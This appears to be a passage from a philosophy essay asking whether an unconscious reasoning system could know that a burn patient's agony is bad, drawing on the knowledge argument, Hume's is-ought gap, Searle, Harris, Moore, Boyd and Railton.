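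Jackson gave up his conclusion in the late 1990s and explained why in two papers, "Postscript on Qualia" and "Mind and Illusion", according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *There's Something About Mary*. He had originally used the argument to defend epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences have no physical effects. But if that view is true, Mary would have gasped in surprise and believed she had learned something even without what it is like to see red. Jackson came to think that this undermines the claim that she has gained knowledge of a non-physical fact. He also came to think that what an experience is like depends entirely on how it represents the world, so Mary begins to represent things in a new way and gains some new abilities, but doesn't discover a new kind of property. The worry about effects also applies to pain, because if the hurt of a burn had no effects, it could hardly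 be what taught Mary that burns are bad.

Crane thinks, in *Subjective knowledge*, that Jackson could have kept the argument but described its conclusion differently. According to Crane, Mary learns a subjective fact, meaning a fact that someone can know only by having certain experiences, and a physicalist can accept that there are such facts. This would not help the system, because there would still be facts about agony that it could never learn, even in a wholly physical world.

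David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow deny that Mary learns any fact. In their view, knowing what an experience is like means having abilities, such as the ability to recognise, remember and imagine it. After her burn, Mary can recognise pain by feeling it and can imagine a deeper burn. If she gains only such abilities, she already knew every fact about pain, including any fact about its badness, and the system could know them all too. It would lack some useful abilities, but it could find substitutes for some of them, such as recognising agony from a scan.

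One objection is that someone can have the ability to imagine an experience without knowing what it is like. Conee describes Martha, who has never seen cherry red but can visualise any shade that lies between two shades she has seen. When someone tells her that cherry red lies midway between burgundy and fire red, she becomes able to imagine it, but she doesn't know what it is like until she does imagine it. *Why the Ability Hypothesis is best forgotten* raises a different objection, that even if Mary gains abilities, we still have to ask whether gaining them involves learning facts, which was the original question.

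The most serious objection to the ability hypothesis is that Mary can reason with what she has learned. Crane points out that "red looks like this" can be true or false. It would be false if someone had shown her a tomato painted blue. Brian Loar noticed that such a claim can also form part of a longer one. Mary could reason that if red looks like this, dogs must either see it the same way or see it differently. A skill can't be true or false, so it can't be part of a longer claim in this way. With pain, the longer claim could be moral, such as "If pain feels like this, then my experiments on rats were crueller than I thought." Mary could not have had that thought before the burn, though she could have reached a similar conclusion, perhaps from evidence of how hard rats work to avoid such pain. But the thought looks like moral reasoning from something she has just learned, so the ability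 hypothesis probably leaves something out.

Earl Conee also denies that Mary learns a new fact, but he thinks she gains acquaintance, which is neither knowledge of facts nor a set of abilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to visiting a city. Someone who has studied maps of Lisbon may know every street, and she gets to know Lisbon itself by going there. Similarly, Mary already knew that pain was bad, and the burn acquainted her with pain itself. This acquaintance might matter a great deal to her without changing any of her moral beliefs. Crane doubts that she gains only acquaintance, because she can now also say truly that pain feels like this. And if "acquaintance" just means having the experience, Conee's answer is trivial, because everyone agrees that Mary has a new experience.

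Most physicalists who respond to Jackson say instead that Mary gets a new concept of a fact she already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who is in Amsterdam and has forgotten who he is. He knows that John is in Amsterdam, but he thinks that he himself is in Venice. When he discovers his mistake he learns something, although he already knew where John was. Mary's new concept is a phenomenal concept, like the one the nurse got from her scald. Loar thinks such a concept is a capacity to recognise the experience when it occurs. Katalin Balog, like David Papineau in his earlier work, thinks that a thought that uses the phenomenal concept of pain contains a sample of pain, much as a sentence about a word can contain the word in quotation marks.

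Philosophers disagree about whether this answer works, because when people have two concepts of one thing, each concept usually picks out a different feature of it. People had separate concepts of the morning star and the evening star because Venus is visible at both times. If the phenomenal concept of pain also depends on a second feature, that feature may be non-physical. Loar replies that a phenomenal concept refers to the experience directly, without relying on any further feature.

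If Mary gains only a new concept from her burn, then "pain is bad" states the same fact before and after it, and she may well have known that fact all along. But she could not have acquired the phenomenal concept by reasoning with physical ones. So if a thinker can see why pain is bad only by using the phenomenal concept, Mary previously had to rely on someone else to have seen it. Mørch suggests another possibility, which would be better for the system. The new concept might be prescriptive, so that using it is more like thinking "make it stop" than like describing anything. Mary would then have acquired a new attitude to pain, and she would not have missed any moral fact.

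Daniel Dennett thinks that if Mary knew everything physical, she would learn nothing when she first saw colour. He argues that we underestimate how much she would know. If someone tried to trick her by showing her a blue banana as her first coloured object, she could look at a scan of her own brain and see that it was in the state other people's brains are in when they see blue. Dennett's case is a little easier to make for pain. If someone gave Mary a pleasant warmth and called it pain, she would notice that she didn't want it to stop and would know that something was wrong. Critics reply that Mary could identify red the moment she saw it and still be learning what red looks like.

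If Dennett is right, Mary knew everything there is to know about why pain is bad before her burn. It isn't clear that the same is true of the system, which has never had an experience of any kind. In the colour story, Mary has seen black, white and grey, and might be able to imagine other colours from those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if Mary could do this, a being with no visual experience at all probably couldn't imagine colours from physical knowledge alone.

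Under all these answers, Mary can correctly say, before her burn, that pain is bad. It is harder to decide whether she would understand what she was saying.

### Borrowed words

Vinding thinks that an unconscious entity would not be wise about ethics. He argues that ethical wisdom requires considering whether anything about suffering makes reducing it a priority, and whether reducing it matters more than making happy people happier. To consider these questions in an informed way, one has to know what "suffering" refers to. Vinding takes this to mean knowing what suffering is like. An unconscious entity doesn't know that, so it can't give an informed answer to either question, however well it reasons.

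The step from knowing which thing a word names to knowing what that thing is like needs the most scrutiny. Hilary Putnam admitted he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he was using the word as other speakers do and some of them could tell the difference. Alter's *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument* retells a similar case by Tyler Burge. A man believes he has arthritis in his ankles and that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. He was wrong about the thigh, but he and the doctor agreed about his ankles all along, so they must have been talking about the same disease.

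Derek Ball applies this to Mary. While still in the room, she can learn from other people that seeing red is more like seeing black than like hearing a trumpet play middle C. If she can believe this, she already has a concept of seeing red, borrowed from people who have seen it. In the same way, the system can believe that the burn patient's agony is more like the nurse's scald than like the taste of sugar. If the doctors told it that it was using "agony" too loosely, it could correct itself, as Burge's patient did. So its word "suffering" can refer to suffering, and it is too strong to claim that the system has no idea what we are talking about.

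Alter accepts for the sake of argument that Mary can borrow the concept, but replies that someone can have a concept without mastering it. Someone who has only heard of prime numbers can talk about them, but can't prove that there are infinitely many. Alter also describes Joe, who knows almost no chemistry, and Josie, an expert. Both can say that water is H2O, but Joe couldn't explain what a molecule is. According to Alter, Mary masters the concept of seeing red only when she leaves the room.

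Vinding's argument is better restated as the claim that the system can refer to suffering but hasn't mastered the concept, and that weighing suffering requires mastery. But the system's position is very different from Joe's. It knows what causes agony, what relieves it, how long it lasts and what people will give up to escape it, and it could correct many doctors on these points. It has most of what makes Josie an expert. Semler describes a third-person concept of pain that someone could apply without ever having felt pain, and this concept may be enough for much of that expertise.

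The system can't consult its own experience to decide how much suffering matters. It isn't obvious how much such experience helps those of us who have it. Nearly all the philosophers who argue about whether reducing suffering takes priority over increasing happiness have suffered, and they still disagree. If having suffered settled Vinding's questions, we would expect more agreement. He could reply that most of them have never been through extreme suffering, or no longer remember it vividly. That may be true, but it would also disqualify most human moral philosophers from judging extreme suffering.

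### From mild pain to no experiences at all

Suppose a junior doctor has had headaches and stubbed toes but has never been in agony. Lee argues in *Knowing What It's Like* that knowledge of what an experience is like comes in degrees, from approximate to exact, so she may have a rough idea of what the burn patient is going through. Her task is harder than Martha's, because Martha has seen shades on either side of cherry red, while agony is well beyond anything the doctor has felt. She may badly underestimate it, but hardly anyone would deny that she knows it is bad.

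A person with congenital insensitivity to pain has no milder bodily pain from which to imagine agony, so she has to extrapolate from other feelings. If she has been terrified or heartbroken, she can think of agony as bad in the way those feelings are. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers mentions the more extreme case of Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who is insensitive to pain and also feels little or no suffering, fear, anxiety or sadness, though she has plenty of pleasant experiences. She would have few, if any, unpleasant feelings to use as a model.

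Other patients have the sensation of pain without the unpleasantness. The Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics' *Pain for Ethicists* notes many published cases of people who report feeling pain and don't mind it. If Mary's cure had left her like this, her first burn would have taught her little about why pain is bad. A woman who has never felt bodily pain but has grieved for a child probably has a better idea. Understanding why pain is bad seems to depend on having felt something with negative valence, whether or not it was pain.

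Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested how people born insensitive to pain judge the pain of others, in two studies with about a dozen patients each. In the first, from 2006, the patients rated verbal descriptions of painful situations much as a comparison group did, and they were about as ready to see pain in people's faces. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which the victim showed no reaction, their pain ratings were lower and more variable than the comparison group's, and they found the clips less upsetting. Patients who scored higher on a measure of emotional empathy tended to rate the pain as worse, a pattern the researchers did not find in the comparison group.

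The 2009 study used fMRI to scan the patients while they saw other people in pain. Two brain regions that respond both to one's own pain and to other people's responded normally, although the patients had never felt such pain themselves.

The results suggest that people who have never felt pain can still learn a lot about it when there are visible signs. The burn patient shows almost none, so his case is closest to the clips, where these people did worst, although the system also has his scan.

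But these studies are weak evidence about a mind with no experiences. The patients were conscious, and they could probably draw on fear or grief when they imagined someone else's pain. The link with empathy suggests that some did. They also had human brains, which may be built to respond to distress, and had grown up among people who winced and cried. The tasks mostly measured how much pain they thought someone was in. That bears on whether experience can be inferred from physical facts, but a person could rate every clip correctly without knowing why pain is bad.

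To remove fear and grief as well, we need an imaginary case. Chalmers describes philosophical Vulcans, named after the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*, who consciously see, hear and think but never feel anything as good or bad. He uses them to argue about moral status, meaning whether a being matters for its own sake, and thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive. He also supposes that Vulcans can judge some goals to be important, such as advancing science or helping those around them, and thinks such judgements can be justified without any feeling, much as mathematical beliefs can. If so, a Vulcan could be justified in believing that some things matter, though it would have no example of a bad feeling from its own life.

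One of Chalmers's arguments about moral status can be adapted to knowledge. Suppose a human's best and worst experiences are only very slightly pleasant or unpleasant. If we trust her when she says that agony is bad, it seems odd to dismiss a Vulcan who says the same, since their experiences differ so little. But a tiny difference in feeling could make a large difference in what someone can understand. A faint itch gives the human an example of an unpleasant feeling, from which she can imagine a similar but far worse one, while the Vulcan has no such example to start from.

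The nurse's zombie twin is at the far end. It would give the same advice about the burn patient as the nurse, for the same stated reasons. Many people would still say that the twin doesn't know what it is talking about, though they might not say this about the Vulcan. But the step from Vulcan to zombie should make little difference to knowing that agony is bad. The Vulcan may have heard every symphony ever written, but this doesn't give it an example of a bad feeling. If acquaintance with badness is what counts, the important loss comes earlier, between the person who has felt grief and the Vulcan.

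Part of the reaction to the zombie may be a judgement about its moral status. Chalmers would save one conscious human over five zombies, and people can easily slip from thinking that a being doesn't matter to thinking that its opinions don't count. A better reason to treat the zombie differently from the Vulcan is that the Vulcan's own experiences let it reject the theory that nobody feels anything, while the unconscious reasoner can't reject it on the same grounds. This gives the Vulcan an advantage in deciding whether the burn patient feels anything, but not in deciding whether his agony is bad.

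## From facts to values: the is-ought gap

Even a reasoner that knew everything about the burn patient's agony would still have to work out that someone ought to do something about it. David Hume raised the difficulty with this step in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He noticed that the moral philosophers he read would begin by proving that God exists, or by making observations about people, and would say only what is or is not so. Then, without warning, they would start saying what people ought or ought not to do. Hume thought this change was easy to miss but "of the last consequence", meaning extremely important. Because "ought" expresses something new, he argued, an author who uses it should explain how it can follow from sentences that don't contain it. It seemed "altogether inconceivable" to him that it could.

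Philosophers still argue about what Hume meant. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, takes him to be making a point about logic. A valid argument only draws out what its premises already contain, so if "ought" is in the conclusion, it must also be in the premises. The logic textbook that Hume probably knew dealt largely with syllogisms, such as "All burns hurt; this is a burn; so this hurts", and the conclusion of a valid syllogism never contains a term that its premises lack. In the mid-twentieth century, R. M. Hare and others took Hume to mean that moral judgements don't state facts at all and are more like orders or exclamations. Pigden objects that Thomas Reid, who firmly believed in moral facts, accepted Hume's remark.

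Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, connects the remark to the arguments preceding it. In one of these, Hume says that a reader who looks for the vice in a wilful murder will find passions, motives, choices and thoughts, but no vice until he looks inside himself and finds a feeling of disapproval. If moral judgement consists in such feelings, the system on the ward can't make moral judgements. It could discover from the nurse's brain that she disapproves of leaving the man in pain, but it couldn't disapprove itself. This is a real worry about unconscious reasoners, but it depends on Hume's theory of moral feeling, and one can accept his remark about "is" and "ought" without accepting that theory.

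### The inference on the ward

Written out in full, the system's reasoning about the burn patient goes like this:

1. The man's brain is in state B.
2. Anyone whose brain is in state B is in agony.
3. So the man is in agony.
4. So there is reason to stop it.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. But the pain scientist who doesn't know whether agony counts against anything could accept all three and reject line 4 without contradicting himself. To reach line 4, the system has to add its two bridge premises, that agony is bad and that there is reason to stop whatever is bad.

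More facts about the man won't replace the bridge premises. The system could add that he desperately wants the pain to stop, but then it would need the premise that there is reason to give people what they desperately want. In Pigden's religious example, "I ought to do X" doesn't follow from "God commands that I do X" without the premise that I ought to do what God commands.

A conscious doctor needs a bridge premise too. Suppose she was once badly burned, remembers what it was like, and concludes from the man's injuries that he feels the same. She has reached line 3 in a different way, but line 4 still doesn't follow. She might add that her own pain was horrible. If "horrible" only describes how she felt and how much she wanted the pain to stop, she has just added another fact about herself. If it means that the pain was bad, she has already started to use a bridge premise. She may have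 a better way than the system to learn that agony is bad, if feeling pain can reveal its badness, but she still needs the premise, so giving the system experiences would not make its inference valid.

### Prior's disjunction

Philosophers call the logical version of Hume's point Hume's law. *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (Vranas, 2010) states it as the thesis that no satisfiable set of descriptive sentences entails a normative sentence. A set of sentences is satisfiable if all of them could be true together, and it entails a conclusion if the conclusion can't be false while they are all true. The law covers only satisfiable sets because an unsatisfiable set entails every sentence, including normative ones.

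The logician Arthur Prior defended the law as a young man and attacked it in 1960. He pointed out that if tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an either-or sentence is true as long as one half of it is. Now suppose that tea-drinking is not common in England. Together with the same either-or sentence, this entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. (Prior was a New Zealander.)

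Hume's law is false whether the either-or sentence is normative or descriptive. If it is normative, the first argument derives a normative conclusion from a fact about tea. If it is descriptive, the second argument derives a normative conclusion from two descriptive premises.

The trick wouldn't help the staff decide about the dose. From the man's agony, the system can deduce that either he is in agony or they ought to raise his dose. To conclude from this that they ought to raise it, the system would have to learn that he is not in agony, and then it would lose its grounds for the either-or sentence. But even a useless counterexample makes the law false as stated, so anyone who wanted to keep the law had to restate it.

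### Two repairs

Pigden noticed that Prior's trick works just as well with the word "hedgehogs". From "Tea-drinking is common in England", we can validly infer "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". We learn nothing about hedgehogs from this, because we could replace "hedgehogs" with any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument would still be valid.

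Pigden proved that this always happens in standard logic. If a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace it with anything of the same type and the argument stays valid. This is because premises that don't contain the word put no limits on what it means. If some replacement made the conclusion false while the premises stayed true, we could give the original word that meaning, and the original argument would be invalid too.

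We can use this result to test the inference on the ward, "He is in agony, so we ought to relieve him." Replacing "ought to" with "refuse to" gives "He is in agony, so we refuse to relieve him." That inference is plainly invalid, so the original is invalid too.

But this repair doesn't cover logical words such as "and" and "not", and many logicians think "ought" is one too. They study its rules in deontic logic. Pigden replies that there is no such logic. He complains, for example, that the standard version gives us a duty to see to it that it is either raining or not raining. As Pigden (2025) explains in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, Gerhard Schurz accepts that "ought" may be a logical word and instead proves that everything it governs is replaceable. So Prior could just as well have concluded that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be pampered.

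Gillian Russell's *How to Prove Hume's Law* offers a more general repair. Deontic logicians usually say that we ought to do something if we do it in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where things are as they should be. "The man is in agony" is descriptive because it stays true whichever possible worlds we count as ideal. "We ought to relieve him" is normative because it becomes false if we count a world where we don't relieve him as ideal. The premise is still true in that case but the conclusion is false, so the premise doesn't entail the conclusion.

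Russell's theorem is that descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion unless they guarantee it whichever worlds count as ideal. Prior's first argument falls under the exception, because the fact about tea is enough to make the either-or sentence true. His second argument uses the either-or sentence as a premise, and that premise isn't descriptive. If tea-drinking is uncommon, its truth depends on what New Zealanders deserve, so changing which worlds count as ideal can make it false.

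The exception also covers a more serious counterexample, which George Mavrodes published in 1964. If "ought" implies "can", then when the nurse can't give a drug, it's not true that she ought to give it. The system could reach this conclusion from facts alone. But the conclusion holds whichever worlds are ideal, so it can't favour relieving the man over leaving him in pain when the staff could do either.

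Maitzen accuses Pigden and Schurz of begging the question, because they use a sentence's role in an argument to decide whether it counts as moral. Russell is less open to this charge because her test for a normative sentence depends only on what happens to the sentence when we redraw the line, not on the argument it appears in.

She also proves four other barriers in the same way, each of which applies on the ward. Her book *Barriers to Entailment* (2023) argues that the case for Hume's law is as strong as the case for these four.

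| Barrier | What the system might know | What it could not deduce from this |
|---|---|---|
| Particular to universal | Patients 1 to 3,000 were in state B and in agony | Everyone in state B is in agony |
| Past to future | The man was in agony all night | He will be in agony tomorrow |
| Actual to necessary | State B goes with agony | State B must go with agony |
| Without "I" to with "I" | The system on this ward has made a mistake | I have made a mistake |
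| Descriptive to normative | The man is in agony | We ought to relieve him |

We can't deduce claims about tomorrow from claims about yesterday, but nobody infers from this that claims about tomorrow can't be true. Pigden therefore concludes that Hume's law gives no support to the view that moral claims don't state facts. Hare may have been right about moral language, but he would need a different argument.

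### Searle's promise

John Searle, in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), tried to reach an "ought" from a fact about what someone said:

1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

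Grünberg sets out the extra premises that each step needs. Line 2 follows only if the conditions for making a promise hold. Jones must not be acting in a play, for instance. Line 3 requires that all promises are acts of placing oneself under an obligation, which Searle takes to be part of what promising is. Line 4 requires that people who place themselves under an obligation are under one, other things being equal. Line 5 requires that people ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, again other things being equal. Searle thought none of these premises had to be a moral principle.

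Searle's argument relies on a distinction between brute and institutional facts. It is a brute fact that Jones made certain sounds, but an institutional fact that he promised, because promises could not exist without the practice of promising, just as checkmate could not exist without chess. Constitutive rules create such practices, and Searle thinks one constitutive rule of promising is that a promise creates an obligation. Butchard and D'Amico (2018), in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics*, treat these constitutive connections as central to his position and think the derivation was not the disaster that some critics claim.

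The standard objection is that the rules of a practice settle only what someone ought to do according to the practice. The rules of an imaginary society might require a man who says certain words in public to kill his sister's lover. A visiting anthropologist can report that a man has said the words and that the local rules now require him to kill, without thinking that he ought to do it. Similarly, the facts may show that Jones ought to pay according to the rules of promising. To conclude that he really ought to pay, we also need the bridge premise that people ought to do what those rules require.

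*Facts, Promising and Obligation* (1975) locates the problem at an earlier step in the derivation. It accepts that anyone who has promised has some obligation to do what he promised, but denies that we can establish on purely factual grounds that he has promised. Grünberg points out a further difficulty with the phrase "other things being equal". Searle admitted that deciding whether other things are equal often involves evaluation. If Smith wants the five dollars to buy poison for his wife, we have to judge how much that matters. According to Jaggar (1974), Searle seems to have found none of the early refutations convincing, and he answered many of them in a revised version of the argument in *Speech Acts*. But the anthropologist's position looks coherent, so the derivation probably needs a bridge premise.

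Even if Searle's derivation worked, it wouldn't help the system much. Suppose the nurse told the man before the tube went in, "I promise we won't let you suffer." On Searle's view, the system could deduce from a recording that she ought to keep him comfortable, without the premise that suffering is bad. But most people in agony have been promised nothing of the kind, and there would be reason to help them anyway. Unlike a promise, agony is not an institutional fact, and its badness doesn't depend on a rule that people adopted.

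### Harris's moral landscape

In *Facts & Values* (Harris, 2024), the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris restates the argument of his book *The Moral Landscape*. He argues that conscious minds can flourish or suffer, and that the laws of nature determine which conditions make them do so. Questions about how minds can flourish therefore have right and wrong answers, which science could in principle find. Harris thinks nothing else could matter to anyone, so these are also the answers to moral questions. He pictures all possible experience as a landscape with peaks of well-being and valleys of misery, and ethics as the problem of finding a way up. There may be many peaks, but if Adam and Eve were the only people on earth, they clearly wouldn't reach one by taking turns to smash each other in the face with a rock.

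If this is right, an unconscious reasoner with enough brain science could map the landscape and tell us how to increase well-being. But it would first have to know that well-being is what matters. Harris defends that premise by asking us to consider "the worst possible misery for everyone". He claims that this is bad if the word "bad" means anything, and that nobody can coherently doubt it.

In August 2013 Harris offered $2,000 for the best refutation in under 1,000 words, and $20,000 if it changed his mind. *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, Blackford and Born, 2014) presents the result. The philosopher Russell Blackford judged more than 400 entries and chose an essay by Ryan Born. Born objects that Harris has to assume two things that science can't establish: that the good is whatever supports the well-being of conscious creatures, and that people ought to maximise it. Scientists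 can fill in the details only after someone has granted these assumptions.

Harris compared his assumptions to the values all scientists take for granted, such as logical consistency and respect for evidence, and to medicine's assumption that health is good. Born rejects both comparisons. Physicists can respect evidence without knowing which theory it will favour, whereas Harris's assumptions decide the main questions of ethics before research begins. And medicine that didn't aim at health would hardly be medicine, but people do study ethics without assuming that well-being is the highest good.

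Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, replied that no science can derive its judgements from descriptions of the world alone. Physicists, for example, rely on logic, but they can't use logic to show that logic is reliable without circular reasoning. Harris argued that all inquiry starts from a few indispensable intuitions, and he counted the badness of the worst possible misery among them. He also denied that he had decided the main questions in advance, since some peaks of the moral landscape, which represent the greatest well-being, may be stranger than anyone can imagine.

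He is right that a science can be respectable without proving its starting points. If the belief that agony is bad were as secure as the belief that evidence matters, the staff could rely on it. But this would only make the bridge premise a reasonable assumption, and Hume's objection is that it can't be derived from facts. The argument brings Harris closer to the claim that science should inform our moral judgements, which Warren calls obviously true in *The Worst Possible Misery for Anyone*. For example, someone who wants to know whether the death penalty is just should hear what sociologists have found about racial disparities.

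The comparison with logic also has a weak point, because the system needs logic and evidence at every stage of its brain science but never needs the premise that agony is bad. It can predict what the man would say if he could speak, and how much remifentanil would suppress his pain signature, without assuming anything about value. Harris could answer that the system can't do ethics without the premise, because people who talk about good and evil with no thought for well-being are misusing the words. He compares them to a creationist who calls his doctrine physics. The pain scientist would then know what "ethics" refers to, but he could still ask why he should act on it.

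The premise about the worst possible misery is also weaker than it seems. It doesn't entail that one man's agony is bad when everyone else is comfortable, though hardly anyone would deny that it is. It is even further from entailing that people ought to maximise total well-being, as Blackford noted in his report on the contest. Knowing that universal agony is bad wouldn't help intensive care staff decide which of two patients should get the last bed.

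In another argument, which he calls the core of his case, Harris imagines a near-perfect society in which a few people still want to torture their neighbours. A painless update to everyone's brain then removes such desires. He argues that the former sadists would see that they had been wrong, because they hadn't known what they were missing. But an update that made everyone love cruelty might leave gentle people just as sure that they had been wrong, so we would need to know already which update was an improvement.

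Harris's most radical reply to Hume is that "ought" sentences are descriptive. He claims that "You shouldn't lie" is synonymous with "Lying needlessly complicates people's lives, destroys reputations, and undermines trust". But a con man could accept the second sentence and reject the first. He would be wrong, but he wouldn't be contradicting himself, as he would if he called someone a married bachelor. Harris also says that "should" and "ought" indicate that some experiences are better than others. That is more plausible, but "better" is itself a value word, so we would still have to derive what is better from the facts.

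### Learning what one cannot deduce

The system therefore can't deduce from brain scans, or from any other descriptive facts, that it ought to raise the man's dose. *In defense of the gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that this leaves moral realists with inference to the best explanation, accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Scientists rely on such reasoning all the time, and the system needs it to learn what any patient feels. If it can know what a patient feels without deducing it, the barrier to deduction alone doesn't rule out its knowing that agony is bad.

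Moral and natural properties might also be linked by an empirical identity. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, which nobody could have deduced from the meanings of the words. Badness might likewise turn out to be some natural property of experiences, although G. E. Moore thought it could not be. Pigden accepts that Hume's law leaves room for such a discovery. The identity could then serve as a bridge premise, and the system could use it just as a conscious doctor would.

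Logic does not rule out either route, but both require more than that. When the system extrapolates from 3,000 patients to everyone in state B, the next patient could prove it wrong. It is much less clear what observation could count against the premise that agony is bad, or what the badness of agony would explain that the agony alone does not.

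## Naturalistic moral realism: value as a natural fact

Naturalistic moral realists hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, so research can uncover them. They think badness explains things in much the way illness does. If they are right, "agony is bad" could be a discovery about agony, as "water is H2O" was a discovery about water, and the system on the ward could make or check that discovery.

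But the chemists already knew which liquid to analyze, because people used "water" for the clear, tasteless one that falls as rain and fills rivers. Before anyone can investigate badness, something must likewise determine which property "bad" names, and naturalists disagree about what determines it.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore attacked naturalism with what philosophers now call the open question argument. If someone claims that goodness is pleasure, we can ask, "Granted that this is pleasant, is it good?" Someone can understand every word of that question and still be unsure of the answer, so the question is open. "Granted that he is a bachelor, is he unmarried?" is closed, because anyone who hesitates hasn't understood it. Moore thought the first question would stay open whichever natural property replaced pleasure, and concluded that goodness is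 not a natural property. The pain scientist can likewise ask, "Granted that this man is in agony, is his state bad?" and seems to understand the question.

The open question argument shows at most that two terms differ in meaning, and they may still name one property. People could once wonder whether water was a compound without misunderstanding the word "water", and it was a compound all along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), most specialists now think the argument has no force against naturalism as such. Most philosophers think it refutes the narrower view that moral words have definitions in descriptive terms, but defenders of that view reply that a correct definition may not be obvious. They add that even if "good" has one correct definition, it has infinitely many incorrect ones, so many failed attempts to find the correct one are little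 evidence that none exists.

Richard Boyd, Peter Railton and Frank Jackson each give a different account of what "good" and "bad" refer to. To compare them, suppose the burn patient's brother will arrive in the morning. Deep sedation would end the patient's agony, but he would sleep through the visit, which may be their last. A lighter dose would leave him in severe pain but able to hear his brother. The staff ask the system which would be better.

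### Boyd's cluster of goods

In *How to Be a Moral Realist*, Boyd (1988) uses health as a model. Healthy people tend to have strong hearts, steady energy and good resistance to infection. These features occur together because each helps maintain the others and because the body has mechanisms that maintain them all. Boyd calls such a group a homeostatic property cluster. Health has no short definition, and medical research has to find out which features belong to the cluster. Some people have only some of the features, and there may be no fact about whether they are healthy.

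Boyd thinks goodness is a cluster of this kind. It contains the things that satisfy important human needs, which probably include medical needs and the needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and physical recreation. In moderation, these goods support one another, and mutual respect, democracy and access to education help hold them together. An action is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens the mechanisms that unite them.

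Boyd uses a causal theory of reference to explain how "good" comes to name this cluster. Roughly, a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. People can therefore refer to a property despite large mistakes. Newton's followers were talking about mass even though they were wrong about space and time. Likewise, someone who thinks that goodness is whatever God commands can be talking about the cluster, as long as human well-being helps to determine what that person calls good.

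An unconscious reasoner would therefore have to find out what humans need, what sustains those goods together, and whether this cluster regulates our use of "good". Boyd says observation plays the same part here as in any other science, and that much of the evidence comes from history. For example, he thinks people could see how morally peculiar slavery was only after the first experiments with democracy, and an unconscious reasoner can read the records of those experiments.

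Boyd counts introspection and sympathy as kinds of observation, and thinks that normal people need sympathy to recognise how well off others are. But he says other thinking systems might assess moral facts without anything like sympathy, by applying a powerful theory of human psychology. He suspects that some con artists already do this. Lane uses research on psychopaths to argue that moral judgement requires emotional as well as rational capacities. That may be true of humans, but psychopaths lack both the usual feelings and the data on other people that such a system would have, so Lane's argument doesn't refute Boyd's suggestion.

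The system may depend on experience in a less direct way. On Boyd's account, moral inquiry can improve our beliefs only if some of them are roughly true at the start. He thinks humans met this condition because evolution gave us the ability to recognise many of our own needs. An unconscious reasoner feels no hunger or loneliness, so it would have to take its first beliefs about human needs from people who can feel, which it can do by reading what they have written.

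In the sedation case, the system would find that love, relief from pain and control over one's life all belong to the cluster but conflict here. Boyd expects some hard moral questions to have no answer, so the system might be correct to say that neither option is better.

### Railton's informed adviser

In his 1986 paper "Moral Realism", Peter Railton begins with what is good for a particular person. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete information about Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances and reasons without error. This knowledge may change what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, so Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. He would want himself to want clear liquids, so clear liquids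 are good for Lonnie. For Railton, in general, something is good for a person if it satisfies an interest that his fully informed self would endorse for him in his actual situation.

Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and what he can get to drink. His adviser, Lonnie-Plus, would respond to those facts but doesn't make the liquids good for him. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might give a certain decay event a probability of one fifth, but the event has that probability because of the laws of physics, whatever anyone thinks.

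Value can therefore help explain what happens to people. Tad, a traveller in the same condition as Lonnie, wants clear liquids and drinks them. We can explain why he recovers and Lonnie doesn't by saying that Tad's wants fitted his interests better. If Lonnie happens to buy some 7-Up and feels better, he may learn to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, without ever understanding why they help.

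Railton then defines right and wrong by a standard that counts everyone's interests equally. Falling short of that standard might have effects as well, since a society that ignores some people's interests may be more prone to revolution.

An outside observer does very well in Lonnie's case. Railton notes that introspection often fails to detect dehydration, so the system would learn more from a blood test than Lonnie learns from his feelings. The burn patient's choice is much harder, because his adviser has to compare a night of agony with missing his brother.

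### Does the adviser need to have felt pain?

Railton's adviser has "complete and vivid knowledge" of the person and his environment. Textbook knowledge of agony is hardly vivid. If full information includes what agony is like, the burn patient's adviser must have had experiences, and Mary couldn't have advised anyone about pain before her burn.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati have argued that nobody could be fully informed in this way, because what we know affects what our experiences are like. An adviser who knows that the patient's pain will end on Thursday can't also know what it is like for the patient to wonder whether it will ever end.

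Railton has a good reply on the system's behalf. The system only has to work out what the adviser would want, or find the facts the adviser would respond to, rather than be the adviser. In a footnote, he suggests that a general theory of how desires change with beliefs could remove the need for an imaginary adviser.

To build such a theory, the system would need to study people whose desires changed after they learned what something was like, such as burn patients who slept through a visit and later regretted it, or who stayed awake and wished they hadn't. The system could do this without ever having had an experience itself, as long as the patients had. This method would fail for a new drug that caused a state nobody had been in. A human doctor would have the same difficulty, though she could try the drug herself.

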